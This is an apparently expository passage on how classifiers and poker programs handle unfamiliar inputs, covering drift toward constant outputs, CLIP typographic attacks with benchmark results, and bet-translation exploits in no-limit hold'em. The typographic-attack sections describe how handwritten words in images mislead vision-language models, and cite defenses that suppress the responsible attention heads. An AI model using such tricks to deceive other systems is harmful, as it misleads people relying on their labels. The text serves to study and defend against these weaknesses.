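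Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets. The test inputs included rotated digits, noisy photographs, sketches of objects that the networks had learned to classify from photographs, skin images from other countries, and product reviews by other customers. To score how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. As the score rose, the outputs generally moved closer to the constant. The pattern held for three kinds of loss and for both image and text networks.

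Each layer of the network multiplies the features it receives by weights and adds fixed numbers called *biases*. Training aligns the weights with the features that familiar inputs produce. An unfamiliar input produces features that point partly in other directions, so the product is smaller. This loss of signal grows from layer to layer, until the biases largely determine the output. Kang and colleagues measured this shrinkage in the later layers. They also calculated the network's output with the features at a late layer set to zero, and the result was close to the optimal constant solution.

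They proved a version of this for simplified ReLU networks. When these networks are deep and wide, features keep their size only if they lie close to a single direction in each layer. The evidence that unfamiliar inputs miss that direction comes from the experiments, not the proof.

Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. When they altered digits to fool an MNIST classifier, the features became larger and the outputs moved away from the constant. The same happened when they added speckled noise to photographs of faces given to a network that estimates age. The network gave higher ages as the noise increased, perhaps because it treated rough texture as wrinkles. An opponent who can adjust an image pixel by pixel should therefore be able to avoid the drift toward the constant. Without that control, an opponent may still be able to exploit the drift if a single class dominates the training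 data, because a badly garbled image will probably receive that label. The opponent wouldn't need to work out what the image resembles.

A designer can also choose the constant answer that a network tends toward on unfamiliar images. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible action, which was 1 for the right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 on average, so a network that predicts the average reward for each action will abstain. The network abstained more often as images became less familiar, whereas an ordinary classifier almost never did.

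### Whether the findings conflict

Nearest labels, constant answers and near-certainty sound like three incompatible descriptions of the same networks. A small example can produce all of them. Suppose a one-layer network sorts perch from trout using two measurements, x and y. Every training perch has x = 1, every training trout has x = −1, and y is 0 for both, so the network gives y no weight. Its scores are

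perch: 3x + 0.85  trout: −3x

The bias of 0.85 gives perch a probability of 0.70 when x is 0, which matches their share of the training data.

| Input (x, y) | Nearest training fish | Label and confidence |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | trout | trout, 0.99 |
| (−0.2, 1) | trout | trout, 0.59 |
| (−0.05, 1) | trout | perch, 0.63 |
| (−5, 100) | trout | trout, almost 1 |

At (−0.2, 1) the output has moved most of the way towards the constant, but the label is still the nearest one. Both can be true because drift concerns the probabilities, while nearest category generalization concerns only which of them is highest. At (−0.05, 1) the remaining signal is too weak to outweigh the bias, so the network outputs the more common fish instead of the nearer one. Multiplying both coordinates by 100 gives (−5, 100), where the signal is strong again and the confidence is almost 1, which follows from the theorem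 about distant inputs.

The theorem doesn't contradict Kang and colleagues' results, because it concerns inputs that grow without limit. Their proof assumes inputs of limited size, and their image experiments use pixel values, which have a maximum.

The two sets of experiments also covered partly different inputs. Kang and colleagues studied only covariate shift and did not test classes absent from training, so their results don't establish that a network's predictions drift when the input belongs to a new class, such as a truck when the training data contained none.

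Both groups tested CIFAR10 networks on noisy photographs, and their results are consistent. Kang and colleagues found that the outputs approached the constant answer as noise increased. Yang and colleagues found that an ordinary network's pixel agreement fell from 34% at the lowest of five noise levels to 22% at the highest, as one would expect if the signal favoring the nearest label were fading. The TRADES(2) network's agreement fell only from 40% to 38%. The groups used different networks, so the comparison is suggestive but not a direct test. CIFAR10's classes are also equally common, so the constant answer favors none of them and even a faint signal can determine the label.

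Labels that matched the nearest image's were correct more often. At the highest noise level, the ordinary network correctly labeled 66% of the images to which it gave the nearest image's label and 27% of the others.

However, pixel distance is a poor guide to how hard an image is to classify. Reducing the contrast of CIFAR10 photographs as far as the test allowed cut their average distance from the training images from 9.2 to 3.4, because washed-out pictures differ less from other images. Any claim that agreement or drift depends on distance therefore has to specify how distance is measured.

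### Models that choose the nearest words

For some image classifiers, no experiment is needed to find out whether they choose the nearest category, because the programmer has written the rule into the procedure. CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, is the best-known example. It learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet, as *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) recounts, and it produces embeddings of images and texts that one can compare directly. To build a classifier, a developer writes a list of labels and computes an embedding for each. The program then gives an image the label with the highest *cosine similarity*:

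similarity = (u·v) / (|u| |v|)

where u is the image's embedding and v the label's. The similarity is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose the embedding for "apple" is (1, 0) and the one for "iPod" is (0, 1). A photograph with the embedding (0.9, 0.3) has similarities of 0.95 and 0.32, so the program labels it an apple. The developer can change the list without retraining the model, but every image still receives one of the labels on it.

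Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that CLIP used text inside a picture to classify the picture. They called exploiting this a *typographic attack*. In two of their examples, described by The Decoder, CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten note saying "iPod" as an iPod, and a dog as a pizza when the word "pizza" appeared in the picture. In the example above, the note might move the photograph's embedding to (0.5, 0.9), lowering its similarity to "apple" to 0.49 and raising its similarity to "iPod" to 0.87.

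OpenAI traced the effect to units in the network that respond to an idea in any form. One responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. Another responded to both piggy banks and a row of dollar signs, and adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog was enough to make the network label it a piggy bank.

The nearest-category rule worked as designed in these cases, but the embeddings placed the images too close to the wrong labels. This makes typographic attacks unusually convenient, since an attacker needs only pen and paper and can expect the label to match the word they write. Whether the attacker gains anything depends on what someone uses the label for.

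### How well the attack works on later models

For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) took 1,162 photos of hundreds of kinds of objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated word on it. They also made a version of each photo with the word covered. Each model had to label the image with either the object's name or the word on the note. Across 99 CLIP-type models, the visible word reduced accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points.

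They also tested models that pass image embeddings to a language model, which then answers in text. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Accuracy, word covered | Accuracy, word visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (OpenAI's ViT-L-14-336) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| SigLIP (a later alternative to CLIP) | 99.2% | 81.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion parameters | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
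| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

With the word visible, OpenAI's CLIP scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so it was systematically choosing the label that matched the word. The two LLaVA models use that same CLIP network to process images, yet the one with the larger language model was much harder to mislead. Ten CLIP-type networks with identical architecture scored between 68% and 92%, depending on the images and captions they were trained on. Among the CLIP-type models, size made no noticeable difference.

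The two-answer format helps the attacker because the word on the note is always one of the options. A classifier whose list doesn't include "taxi" can't answer "taxi", although the note might still push it towards another wrong label. The figures also cover only models from 2025 and earlier, not the ones that have replaced them. The weakness had shrunk in the best models of that time but hadn't disappeared.

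CLIP-type networks are still used inside larger systems, and researchers have looked for the parts that make them vulnerable to typographic attacks, in which text in an image changes the label it receives. Such a network divides an image into patches, and components called attention heads pass information from the patches to a summary of the whole image. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of these attacks on household robots, describes earlier work that traced the vulnerability to particular heads in the later layers. *Dyslexify* (2025) suppresses the responsible components without retraining the network. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026), Liu, Ye and colleagues developed another way to find the heads that concentrate on text, and stopped them from passing information from the patches to the summary. They report that this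 substantially improved object labeling under attack. In larger models that answer questions about images, replacing the heads' output with zeros also improved accuracy. A system that also has to read documents may need those heads.

Current commercial models have a related weakness. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on images in which a sharply outlined phrase lay over a softly shaded one. People read the shaded phrase correctly 96% of the time. No model did so more than 1% of the time, even with instructions that described both layers, though most read the outlined phrase almost perfectly. When the researchers shrank the images until the outlines vanished, the models read the shaded phrase correctly at least 93% of the time. Someone who knows this can choose which of two visible messages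 such a model will report. The test images contained no objects, so the results do not show how often a written word still changes what these models call an apple.

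## Poker programs and the cost of rounding a bet

A wrong response in poker costs a definite number of chips, so researchers can measure what an opponent gains when a program treats an unfamiliar bet as a familiar one. Most of their work concerns two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. One player starts by putting in a fixed amount, the big blind, and the other puts in half as much. Each player receives two private cards. Five shared cards then appear in three stages, with a round of betting before the first stage and after each one. A player can *fold* and give up the pot (all the chips bet so far), *call* by matching the opponent's bet, or bet more, up to all her remaining chips (going *all-in*). Calling when there is no bet to match is known as *checking*. If nobody folds, the better hand wins the pot.

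Researchers usually measure wins and losses in thousandths of a big blind per hand, or *mbb per hand*. A player who folds every hand loses a big blind half the time and half a big blind the rest of the time, an average of 750 mbb per hand. A program that loses more than this does worse than if it folded every hand.

A player with 20,000 chips has about 20,000 possible bets, as Schmid notes, and the version of poker used in competitions has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Until 2017, all the leading programs solved a smaller version of the game, called an abstraction, that contained only a few bets, often just a pot-sized bet and an all-in bet. An algorithm played the abstraction against itself until its strategy came close to a Nash equilibrium. Each extra bet size made the abstraction much larger. In *State Translation in No-Limit Poker*, Schnizlein (2009) calculated that in a game with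 500 big blinds each, adding a half-pot bet at every opportunity multiplies the number of positions in the betting by about 151.

Large gaps therefore remain between the bet sizes in the abstraction, and an opponent can bet an amount that falls inside one. Such a bet is called an *off-tree action*. *Translation* is the rule that maps it to one or more bets in the abstraction.

### Rounding to the closest bet

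*Hard translation* always picks the closest bet in the abstraction. Several competition programs measured closeness by *geometric similarity*, which is the smaller bet divided by the larger. Suppose the pot is 1, the abstraction contains bets of 0.5 and 1, and the opponent bets 0.75. The similarity to 0.5 is 0.5/0.75, or 0.67, and the similarity to 1 is 0.75/1, or 0.75, so the program responds as if the opponent had bet 1. Between neighboring bets A and B, the program switches from rounding down to rounding up at √(AB), which is about 0.71 here.

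To see what this costs, suppose it is the last round of betting and the opponent has a hand that will lose if the program calls. A bluff of x wins the pot if the program folds and loses x if it calls. If the program calls with probability c, the bluff earns on average

(1 − c) − cx = 1 − c(1 + x)

A bluff's average profit is zero when c = 1/(1 + x), where c is the fraction of the time the program calls and x is the bet as a fraction of the pot. If the program calls less often, bluffs make money on average. If it calls more often, the opponent can stop bluffing and bet only strong hands, which then earn more. In a simple game, the equilibrium strategy calls two thirds of the time against a bet of 0.5, half the time against a bet of 1, and four sevenths of the time (57%) against a bet of 0.75. A program that treats 0.75 as 1 calls it only half the time, so bluffing with a worthless hand earns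 an average of 1 − 0.5 × 1.75 = 0.125, or an eighth of the pot.

The opponent can do slightly better by betting just above the switching point, where a bluff of 0.71 earns 0.145. Just below that point, the program makes the opposite error. It treats a bet of 0.70 as 0.5 and calls 67% of the time instead of 59%, which helps an opponent who wants a call.

The merging argument applies directly, since the opponent can choose among several bets that all get the same response. Schnizlein and colleagues give the example of a program that treats both 0.5 and 1.5 times the pot as a pot-sized bet. An opponent could bet 1.5 times the pot with a strong hand and 0.5 times the pot with a weak one. She could do this without knowing the program's strategy, as long as she knew it responded identically to both bets.

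The gap between a pot-sized bet and an all-in bet can be very large. Suppose each player starts with 1,000 dollars and the pot is 4 dollars after both have matched the big blind. Each player has 998 dollars left, so the switching point is √(4 × 998), or about 63, and the program treats a bet of 63 dollars as a bet of 4. If it calls, the real pot is 130 dollars, but the pot in the abstraction is 12. A second bet of 348 dollars again counts as pot-sized. After another call, the real pot is 826 dollars, but the program chooses its next action from a strategy computed for a pot of 36.

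Researchers discovered how serious this was partly by accident, through a program that nobody had designed to exploit translation. PokeMinn was weak and beat only one other program in a 2007 competition, but it won 42 big blinds a hand from GS3, which finished second overall. Schnizlein, who had worked on PokeMinn, investigated and found that it often bet more than 100 chips into a pot of 12 or fewer and then went all-in. GS3 treated the first bet as pot-sized and called, then folded to the second.

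### Mixing two responses

*Soft translation* chooses at random between the two neighboring bets. Schnizlein and colleagues gave the smaller bet A and the larger bet B weights proportional to

A: A/x − A/B  B: x/B − A/B

A bet that the abstraction contains still maps to itself, and the probabilities change gradually for bets in between. For the bet of 0.75, the weights are 0.167 and 0.25, so the program treats it as 0.5 with probability 40% and as 1 with probability 60%. It calls 56.7% of the time, and the bluff's profit falls from 0.125 to about 0.008.

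The program must round the same bet the same way throughout a hand. If it treated a bet as 0.5 in one round and as 1 in the next, it could reach a point in the abstraction that its own strategy would never have reached, where its computed responses may be poor. Schnizlein and colleagues kept the rounding consistent by tying the random choice to the hand number.

The calling rates also suggest a rule that removes the remaining profit in this example. Let f be the probability of treating x as the smaller bet A. The program calls A with probability 1/(1 + A) and B with probability 1/(1 + B), and its overall calling rate should be 1/(1 + x). So

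f/(1 + A) + (1 − f)/(1 + B) = 1/(1 + x)

and solving for f gives the *pseudo-harmonic* rule:

f(x) = (B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x))

All bet sizes here are fractions of the pot. For x = 0.75, the probability that the program treats the bet as 0.5 is f = 0.375/0.875, or 43%, and it treats the bet as 1 in the other 57% of cases. It then calls exactly four sevenths of the time, and the bluff earns nothing. Ganzfried (2015), in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, gives an example from Claudico, a program he helped to build. If an opponent bets 100 chips into a pot of 500, and the nearest options are a check and a quarter-pot bet, Claudico treats the bet as a check one time in six.

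Ganzfried and Sandholm proposed this rule in *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces*. They argue that a translation rule should meet natural requirements, and that most earlier rules, which had no theoretical justification, violate some of them. The formula meets the obvious ones. It maps A and B to themselves, and the program becomes less likely to treat a bet as A as the bet increases from A to B.

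Ganzfried mentions another desirable property, that small changes to the bets in the abstraction should cause only small changes in translation. Suppose the larger bet, B, is 1 and the opponent bets 0.2. If the smaller bet in the abstraction is 0.1, the earlier soft rule chooses it 80% of the time. If the smaller bet is 0.01, the chance drops to 17%, although both 0.1 and 0.01 are close to a check. The pseudo-harmonic rule chooses the smaller bet 81% of the time in the first case and 68% in the second.

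Ganzfried and Sandholm found that their rule was significantly less exploitable than the earlier rules and performed about as well against programs from the 2012 competition. They also found that, paradoxically, a program can sometimes improve if its designers add bad bets to the abstraction and leave out the best ones.

The derivation of the formula assumes that the hand ends after a single bet, so only the calling rate matters. In a full game, the program must also call with the right hands and then continue with the correct pot size, and mixing two wrong responses doesn't ensure either.

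### A player that ignores its cards

Schnizlein and colleagues tested hard and soft translation in the game where each player has 1,000 dollars and the big blind is 2 dollars. The two versions of their program differed only in translation. Both used the same strategy, computed for an abstraction with only pot-sized and all-in bets. Each opponent played 10 million hands against each version. The table shows each opponent's average winnings in dollars per hand.

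| Opponent | Against hard translation | Against soft translation |
|---|---|---|
| NaïvePA, which ignores its cards | 27.01 | −5.66 |
| Bets large with strong hands, small with others | 5.42 | 1.50 |
| Bets small with strong hands, large with others | −5.16 | −0.95 |
| Uses a strategy computed with 75%-pot bets | 0.01 | 0.07 |

The program lost 18 times as much to NaïvePA as it would have by folding every hand, which would have cost it only 1.50 dollars a hand. In the previous year's competition, the winner, which used hard translation, beat the runner-up by 0.22 dollars a hand.

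NaïvePA checks or calls until the first three shared cards appear. After that it folds to any bet, but if the program checks, NaïvePA makes the largest bet that the program will treat as pot-sized, which in the example above is 63 dollars into a pot of 4. If the program calls, NaïvePA next makes the smallest bet that counts as all-in, about 349 dollars. The program then responds as if NaïvePA had bet nearly 1,000 dollars into a pot of 12, and usually folds. When it does, NaïvePA wins a pot of 130 dollars after risking little more than a third of its remaining chips.

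With soft translation, the program rounds each of these borderline bets up or down at random, with about equal odds. The trick works fully only about a quarter of the time, when the program treats the first bet as pot-sized and the second as all-in. Another quarter of the time, it treats both as pot-sized and is much more likely to call the second, which is disastrous for a player with random cards.

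This defense depended on the program comparing each new bet with the real pot, as it did in the tests above. Schnizlein also tested a version that compared each bet with the pot in the abstraction and adjusted its own bets to bring the two pots closer together. NaïvePA's second bet then needed to be only about 50 dollars, so a failed attempt cost little, and NaïvePA won about 11 dollars a hand even against soft translation. But the opponent that varied its bets with the strength of its hand won less against this version.

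Results against a few chosen opponents therefore don't show which method is safest. To find out, Schnizlein and colleagues used Leduc hold'em, a game small enough for exact calculation, with a six-card deck, one private card each, one shared card and 12 chips per player. They tried eight sets of bet sizes and calculated how much an opponent could win from each seat. Soft translation lowered this amount compared with hard translation in all 16 cases. With pot-sized and all-in bets, an opponent in the first seat could win 1.44 chips a hand against hard translation and 0.92 against soft. For comparison, a player who always folded would lose 1 chip a hand. Adding half-pot and double-pot bets reduced the opponent's winnings to 0.41 against hard translation and 0.23 against soft.

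Giving a program more bet sizes did not always help, an effect that Kroer and Sandholm also noted. Against an opponent in the first seat, a program whose only bet was all-in lost up to 1.19 chips with hard translation and 0.59 with soft. A program that also had a pot-sized bet could lose more in both cases.

Schnizlein also modified soft translation so that the program never took an action that its strategy ruled out for either of the two neighboring bets. This stopped a known attack by NaïvePA, which lost about 25 dollars a hand against the modified version, far more than before. But the exact calculations in Leduc hold'em showed that the change made one program easier to exploit. An opponent who knew the rule could win as much as 2.84 chips a hand from it, compared with 0.61 from the same program with ordinary soft translation.

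### Learning the rule by playing

An opponent without access to the program's code can still find its switching point, because a program using hard translation responds one way to every bet below that point and another way to every bet above it. Schnizlein and colleagues reported that they could estimate the point with high accuracy within 100 hands.

The method starts with 20 bet sizes spread evenly between pot-sized and all-in. It tries each size once and records whether the program folds, calls or raises. For every possible switching point, it calculates how likely the responses would be if the smaller bets shared one set of probabilities and the larger bets shared another. It then tries the bet expected to add most to the confidence in a single switching point, and repeats this until that confidence reaches 99%.

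Schnizlein ran the method 100 times for each of five switching points. It took 67 hands on average for the easiest and 115 for the hardest, and gave a wrong answer between 0% and 4% of the time. Competition matches at the time lasted a couple of thousand hands, which left the opponent plenty of time to profit. The method assumes that the program uses hard translation, since soft translation has no sharp switching point to find, and that the opponent knows the bets on either side of the gap.

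### What a fully informed opponent could win

Full-sized no-limit hold'em is too large for anyone to calculate the best reply to a strategy. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) therefore developed *local best response*, a player whose winnings against a strategy give a lower bound on how exploitable that strategy is. It can look up the probability that the strategy takes each action in any situation, with any private cards.

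At the start of a hand, local best response gives equal probability to every pair of cards the program could hold. Whenever the program acts, local best response multiplies the probability of each pair by the chance that the strategy would take that action with those cards, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the strategy always bets with two aces but bets with a weak pair of cards only a tenth of the time, a bet makes the aces ten times as likely relative to the weak cards. It then calculates the average gain from each bet it might make, on the assumption that neither player will bet again:

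gain = F × P + (1 − F) × [W(P + b) − (1 − W)b]

Here P is the pot, b the bet, F the probability that the program folds, and W the bettor's chance of winning if it calls. If the bettor must also match an earlier bet, losing costs that amount too. With P = 1, b = 0.75, F = 0.5 and W = 0, the gain is 0.125, the same as for the bluff against hard translation.

Because local best response plays by the ordinary rules, it can't win more on average than the best possible reply. It may win much less, since it looks only one bet ahead and often bets too early. Against a program that always calls, the best possible reply wins about 50 big blinds a hand. Local best response won 34 when it could bet from the start, and 49 when it could bet only in the last two rounds.

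Lisý and Bowling tested two older competition programs called Hyperborean, the programs that came second and third in 2016 (Slumbot and Act1), and an experimental program discussed below. The table shows how much local best response won from each, in mbb per hand. In the bottom row, it could choose from 56 bet sizes, from a twentieth of the pot to all-in. In the last two rows, it bet only in the final two rounds.

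| Options for local best response | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 | Program without card buckets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| Also pot-sized and all-in bets | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| Also 56 bet sizes | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

Every competition program could lose more than four times what it would lose by always folding. In the 2016 competition, less than 24 mbb per hand separated any two of the top three, though all were far from perfect play.

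Most of the loss in the competition programs came from the way they handled cards. Their designers used *card bucketing*, which groups hands of similar strength and gives each group a single response. The program that Schnizlein and colleagues used distinguished all 169 kinds of starting hand, but divided hands into only 64 groups after the first three shared cards. To measure the loss without translation, Lisý and Bowling restricted local best response to bets in the Hyperborean programs' own abstractions. It still won 4,743 mbb per hand from the 2013 version and 4,789 from the 2014 version. Allowing all 56 bet sizes raised the first figure to 5,062 and slightly lowered the second. These are minimum figures from an imperfect player, so comparing them shows only roughly how much translation added, but card bucketing was clearly enough to cause a very large loss.

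Schnizlein and colleagues had considered bet rounding more dangerous than card bucketing, because players choose their bets but not their cards. The findings are compatible, because exploiting card buckets requires detailed knowledge of how the program plays each one. Local best response uses this knowledge, but an ordinary opponent doesn't have it. NaïvePA exploited bet rounding using only the switching points.

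Adding bet sizes to a program of fixed size also means reducing card detail, because both take up room in the abstraction. Schnizlein compared programs of equal size in a game where each player had 200 big blinds. One that gave up card detail to include a half-pot bet beat the original by 36 mbb per hand. Another, with three extra bet sizes and a card abstraction 248 times smaller than the original's, finished about level with it. The extra bets made up for the lost card detail in these matches, although a fully informed opponent can exploit coarse card buckets heavily.

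By contrast, the experimental program that Lisý and Bowling tested distinguished every hand but had only pot-sized and all-in bets. An opponent restricted to those bets could win at most 90 mbb per hand, so the program's play against them was close to perfect. When local best response could use all 56 sizes, it won 2,403 mbb per hand against hard translation and 1,981, give or take 224, against soft translation. It won 1,849 against hard translation with only five sizes: the minimum bet, two, four and eight times the pot, and all-in.

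This is the clearest measurement of the loss from rounding, because the program had no card buckets and its strategy was nearly perfect within its abstraction. Soft translation reduced that loss by only about 18%. It had turned NaïvePA's winnings into losses because NaïvePA relied on the program responding predictably to a borderline bet. Local best response instead accounts for the random choice and searches for bets against which the resulting mix of responses does poorly. Schmid calls soft translation "a Band-Aid on a bullet wound", since a program that treats a bet of 12,000 as either 10,000 or 15,000 still has the wrong figures for what it would have to pay and what it could win.

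### Computing a new response to the actual bet

The rules of poker specify what happens after any bet, including one that the abstraction lacks (an off-tree bet). If the pot is 1 and an opponent bets 0.75, a call makes the pot 2.5. A program can therefore add the real bet to its model of the game and solve what follows. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) presents a way to do this during play, called *nested subgame solving*. A *subgame* is the part of the game that remains after a given point. The program starts with a strategy computed in advance, called the blueprint. Each time the opponent makes an off-tree bet, the program constructs the subgame that follows, solves it and adds the result to the blueprint.

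A chess program can work out the best move from the position on the board alone, but in poker the right response also depends on what the opponent could have gained by acting differently earlier, because that affects which hands she is likely to hold. Brown and Sandholm explain this with a game in which player 1 sees how a coin landed and then either sells it or plays. Selling earns her $0.50 if the coin landed heads and costs her $0.50 if it landed tails. If she plays, player 2 guesses how it landed, and she loses $1 if he is right and wins $1 if he is wrong.

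If player 2 always guesses heads, player 1 can average 0.75 by selling on heads and playing on tails. If he always guesses tails, she can average 0.25 by playing on heads and selling on tails. His best strategy is to guess heads a quarter of the time. Playing then earns her 0.50 on heads and −0.50 on tails, the same as selling, so she averages zero. If the two selling prices were swapped, he should guess heads three quarters of the time, even though the rules and payoffs of the guessing would be the same.

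Brown and Sandholm handle this by adding a choice to the subgame before solving it. With each possible hand, the opponent can either enter the subgame or take a fixed *alternative payoff*, which represents what she could have earned elsewhere with that hand. The solution must keep her from gaining much by entering with any hand. In the coin game, the alternative payoffs would be 0.50 for heads and −0.50 for tails. If player 2 guesses heads less than a quarter of the time, player 1 gains by entering on heads, and if he guesses heads more often than that, she gains by entering on tails. The solver therefore finds the right frequency, one quarter, without examining what happens after a sale.

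Some earlier methods could guarantee that a new strategy would be no more exploitable than the blueprint. For an off-tree bet, however, the blueprint has no response of its own. Brown and Sandholm could have created one by translation and calculated what the opponent would earn against it, but the guarantee would then have been relative to a very exploitable strategy. They used estimates from the abstraction instead and gave up the guarantee. For one version of the method, in games where all actions are public, they proved that

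exploitability ≤ lowest achievable exploitability + 2Δ

where Δ is the largest error in the estimated payoffs, and the lowest achievable exploitability is the best that any change to the strategy within the subgames could produce.

The bound is useful only if the estimates are good, and there is some evidence that they can be. Brown and Sandholm solved a shortened form of hold'em that stops after the second round of betting, and found that perfect play earns the second player about 37 mbb per hand. An abstraction 0.02% of the size of that game estimated 35. But a first player using the abstraction's strategy could lose 112 mbb per hand instead of 37. So an abstraction can estimate the value of a position well even if the strategy it produces is poor.

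They used the same shortened game to measure translation. *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (2013) had called for such a test, in a game small enough to calculate exactly and with translation isolated from other sources of error. One player could bet 0.5, 0.75 or 1 times the pot, while the other had an abstraction without the 0.75 bet. Neither used card buckets. The table gives the second player's exploitability.

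| Response to the 0.75 bet | Exploitability, mbb per hand |
|---|---|
| Pseudo-harmonic translation | 1,465 |
| Solving from before the bet, two methods | 148.3 and 149.2 |
| Solving from after the bet, three methods | 119.1 to 150.2 |

The best method cut exploitability by 92%. The unfamiliar bet and its two neighbors are the same as in the earlier example, where the pseudo-harmonic rule reduced the bluffer's profit to zero. In a game with two rounds and several possible raises, an opponent could win almost twice as much from a player using this rule as from one who folds every hand. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) nevertheless describes a randomized form of the rule as the least exploitable known method that needs no computation during play.

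The test favored solving, because only one bet size was missing and the sizes on either side of it were fairly close. Brown and Sandholm found that the blueprint generally needs only a few near-optimal bets for the estimates to be accurate. If the blueprint lacked those bets, or if the opponent's best bet were far more profitable than any in the abstraction, the alternative payoffs could be badly wrong. The theory also covers only two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

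The main practical constraint is computing time. If the program solves from after the bet, it needs one new strategy, for the bet that the opponent actually made. If it solves from before the bet, it must also recompute its responses to all her other options, and if the first bet of a hand is off-tree, it has to solve the whole game again. The larger computation brought no advantage in the test. Libratus, the program that Brown and Sandholm built for a match against professionals, solved subgames only from the third betting round onward, when less of the hand remained.

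*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* describes a solver that reduces computation by looking only part of the way ahead. Where the lookahead stops, the solver lets the opponent choose among several strategies for the rest of the hand, so the program's play doesn't depend on her continuing in one particular way. In a test with the same 0.75 bet, exploitability fell as the opponent was given more strategies.

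By 2021, Schmid considered methods based purely on abstraction mostly obsolete, but the newer programs still leave out most bets when they look ahead. *The Advantage Regret-Matching Actor-Critic* (2020) points out that both Libratus and DeepStack, another program that solves subgames during play, use a reduced set of bets for this. They can respond to the exact bet an opponent has just made, but they plan the rest of the hand as if she will choose from a short list. If she makes a bet that isn't on the list, they have to solve the subgame again.

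## Contests against people and trained opponents

A program with a weakness that a computer can calculate may still lose little in a real match, because people cannot look up its strategy as local best response could. They have to infer its habits from the hands they play, and we can learn how much of the weakness they find only by holding a contest.

### Claudico against four professionals

In April and May 2015, four leading specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em, Doug Polk, Dong Kim, Bjorn Li and Jason Les, played 80,000 hands against Claudico at a casino in Pittsburgh. Claudico was an improved version of the program that had won the 2014 computer competition. Both sides started every hand with 20,000 chips, or 200 big blinds.

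To reduce the effect of luck, the organizers paired the players and dealt each hand twice with the cards reversed. Suppose one player wins 5,000 chips with two aces against Claudico's two kings, and his partner loses 10,000 with the kings against Claudico's aces. Claudico is then 5,000 chips ahead over the two hands.

The professionals won by 732,713 chips, or about 92 mbb per hand. Ganzfried reports that this was statistically significant at the 90% level but not at 95%, so it is reasonable but not conclusive evidence that they were the better players. Some top professionals have beaten each other by more. Kim had beaten another specialist by 139 mbb per hand over 15,000 hands, and Polk had beaten one by 247.

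The loss looks even smaller compared with the thousands of mbb per hand that local best response won from similar programs. Lisý and Bowling did not test Claudico, which may have been harder to exploit because it computed a new strategy for the last betting round of each hand. Even so, the professionals probably won only a small part of what a fully informed opponent could have won.

### Two folds with the wrong pot size

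Ganzfried analyzes two hands in which translation led Claudico to fold when it should have called. The arithmetic is simple if the opponent has gone all-in. A player who has already put in c chips from a stack of S must pay another S − c to compete for a final pot of 2S. Calling beats folding on average if

chance of winning > (S − c) / 2S

In the first hand, Claudico held an ace and a four of the same suit. It put in close to 10,000 chips before any shared cards appeared, and then folded. Translation had rounded the opponent's raise down, so Claudico used a strategy computed for having put in about 7,000. By the formula, a player who has put in 7,000 chips needs to win 32.5% of the time to call an all-in bet, while one who has put in 10,000 needs only 25%. Ganzfried also gives about 25% as the true requirement. The opponent had two nines, against which Claudico would have won about a third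 of the time. Calling would have been worth roughly 3,200 chips more than folding (0.33 × 40,000 − 10,000).

In the second hand, Claudico had put in about 15,000 chips when it folded to an all-in bet after the fourth shared card. It needed only a one-in-eight chance of winning to break even on a call, and it was ahead, with a pair against an opponent who had none. The error began one round earlier, when the opponent raised by slightly less than the smallest raise in the abstraction. Claudico's randomized rule had about a 3% chance of treating this raise as a call, and this time it did. From then on, Claudico played as if the pot held far fewer chips than it did.

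Such an error grows as the hand goes on, because players choose their bets in proportion to the pot. Suppose the real pot is 3,000 chips and the pot in the abstraction is 2,000. Claudico bets two thirds of the real pot and the opponent calls, while the abstraction records a bet of two thirds of its own pot. The pots are now 7,000 and 4,667. After another similar bet and call, they are 16,333 and 10,889. The ratio is the same, but the difference has grown from 1,000 chips to more than 5,000, which matters because stacks are limited. If the opponent now goes all-in, Claudico needs to win 30% of the time to justify a call, but its strategy is based on 36%.

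Claudico's new strategy for the last round used the real pot size, and Polk considered its play in that round the strongest part of the program. Both folds happened before then.

### Why two hands do not explain the match

After the match, Ganzfried and Polk went through the program's logs for these hands. They agreed that both folds would have been reasonable if the pots had been the size the strategy assumed. This is good evidence that translation caused the two folds, but weak evidence about the other 79,998 hands. Claudico put about 25,000 chips into the two pots, which is 3.4% of the professionals' winning margin. The hands were also far from a random sample, because they had stood out to people discussing the match on a poker forum.

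Ganzfried notes that even rare errors can add up when opponents know about them and try to cause them, and Polk seems to have regarded this as Claudico's biggest weakness. That makes it plausible that translation cost Claudico much more than 25,000 chips. Measuring the cost would require going through every hand with a translated bet and comparing Claudico's action with a good response to the actual bet.

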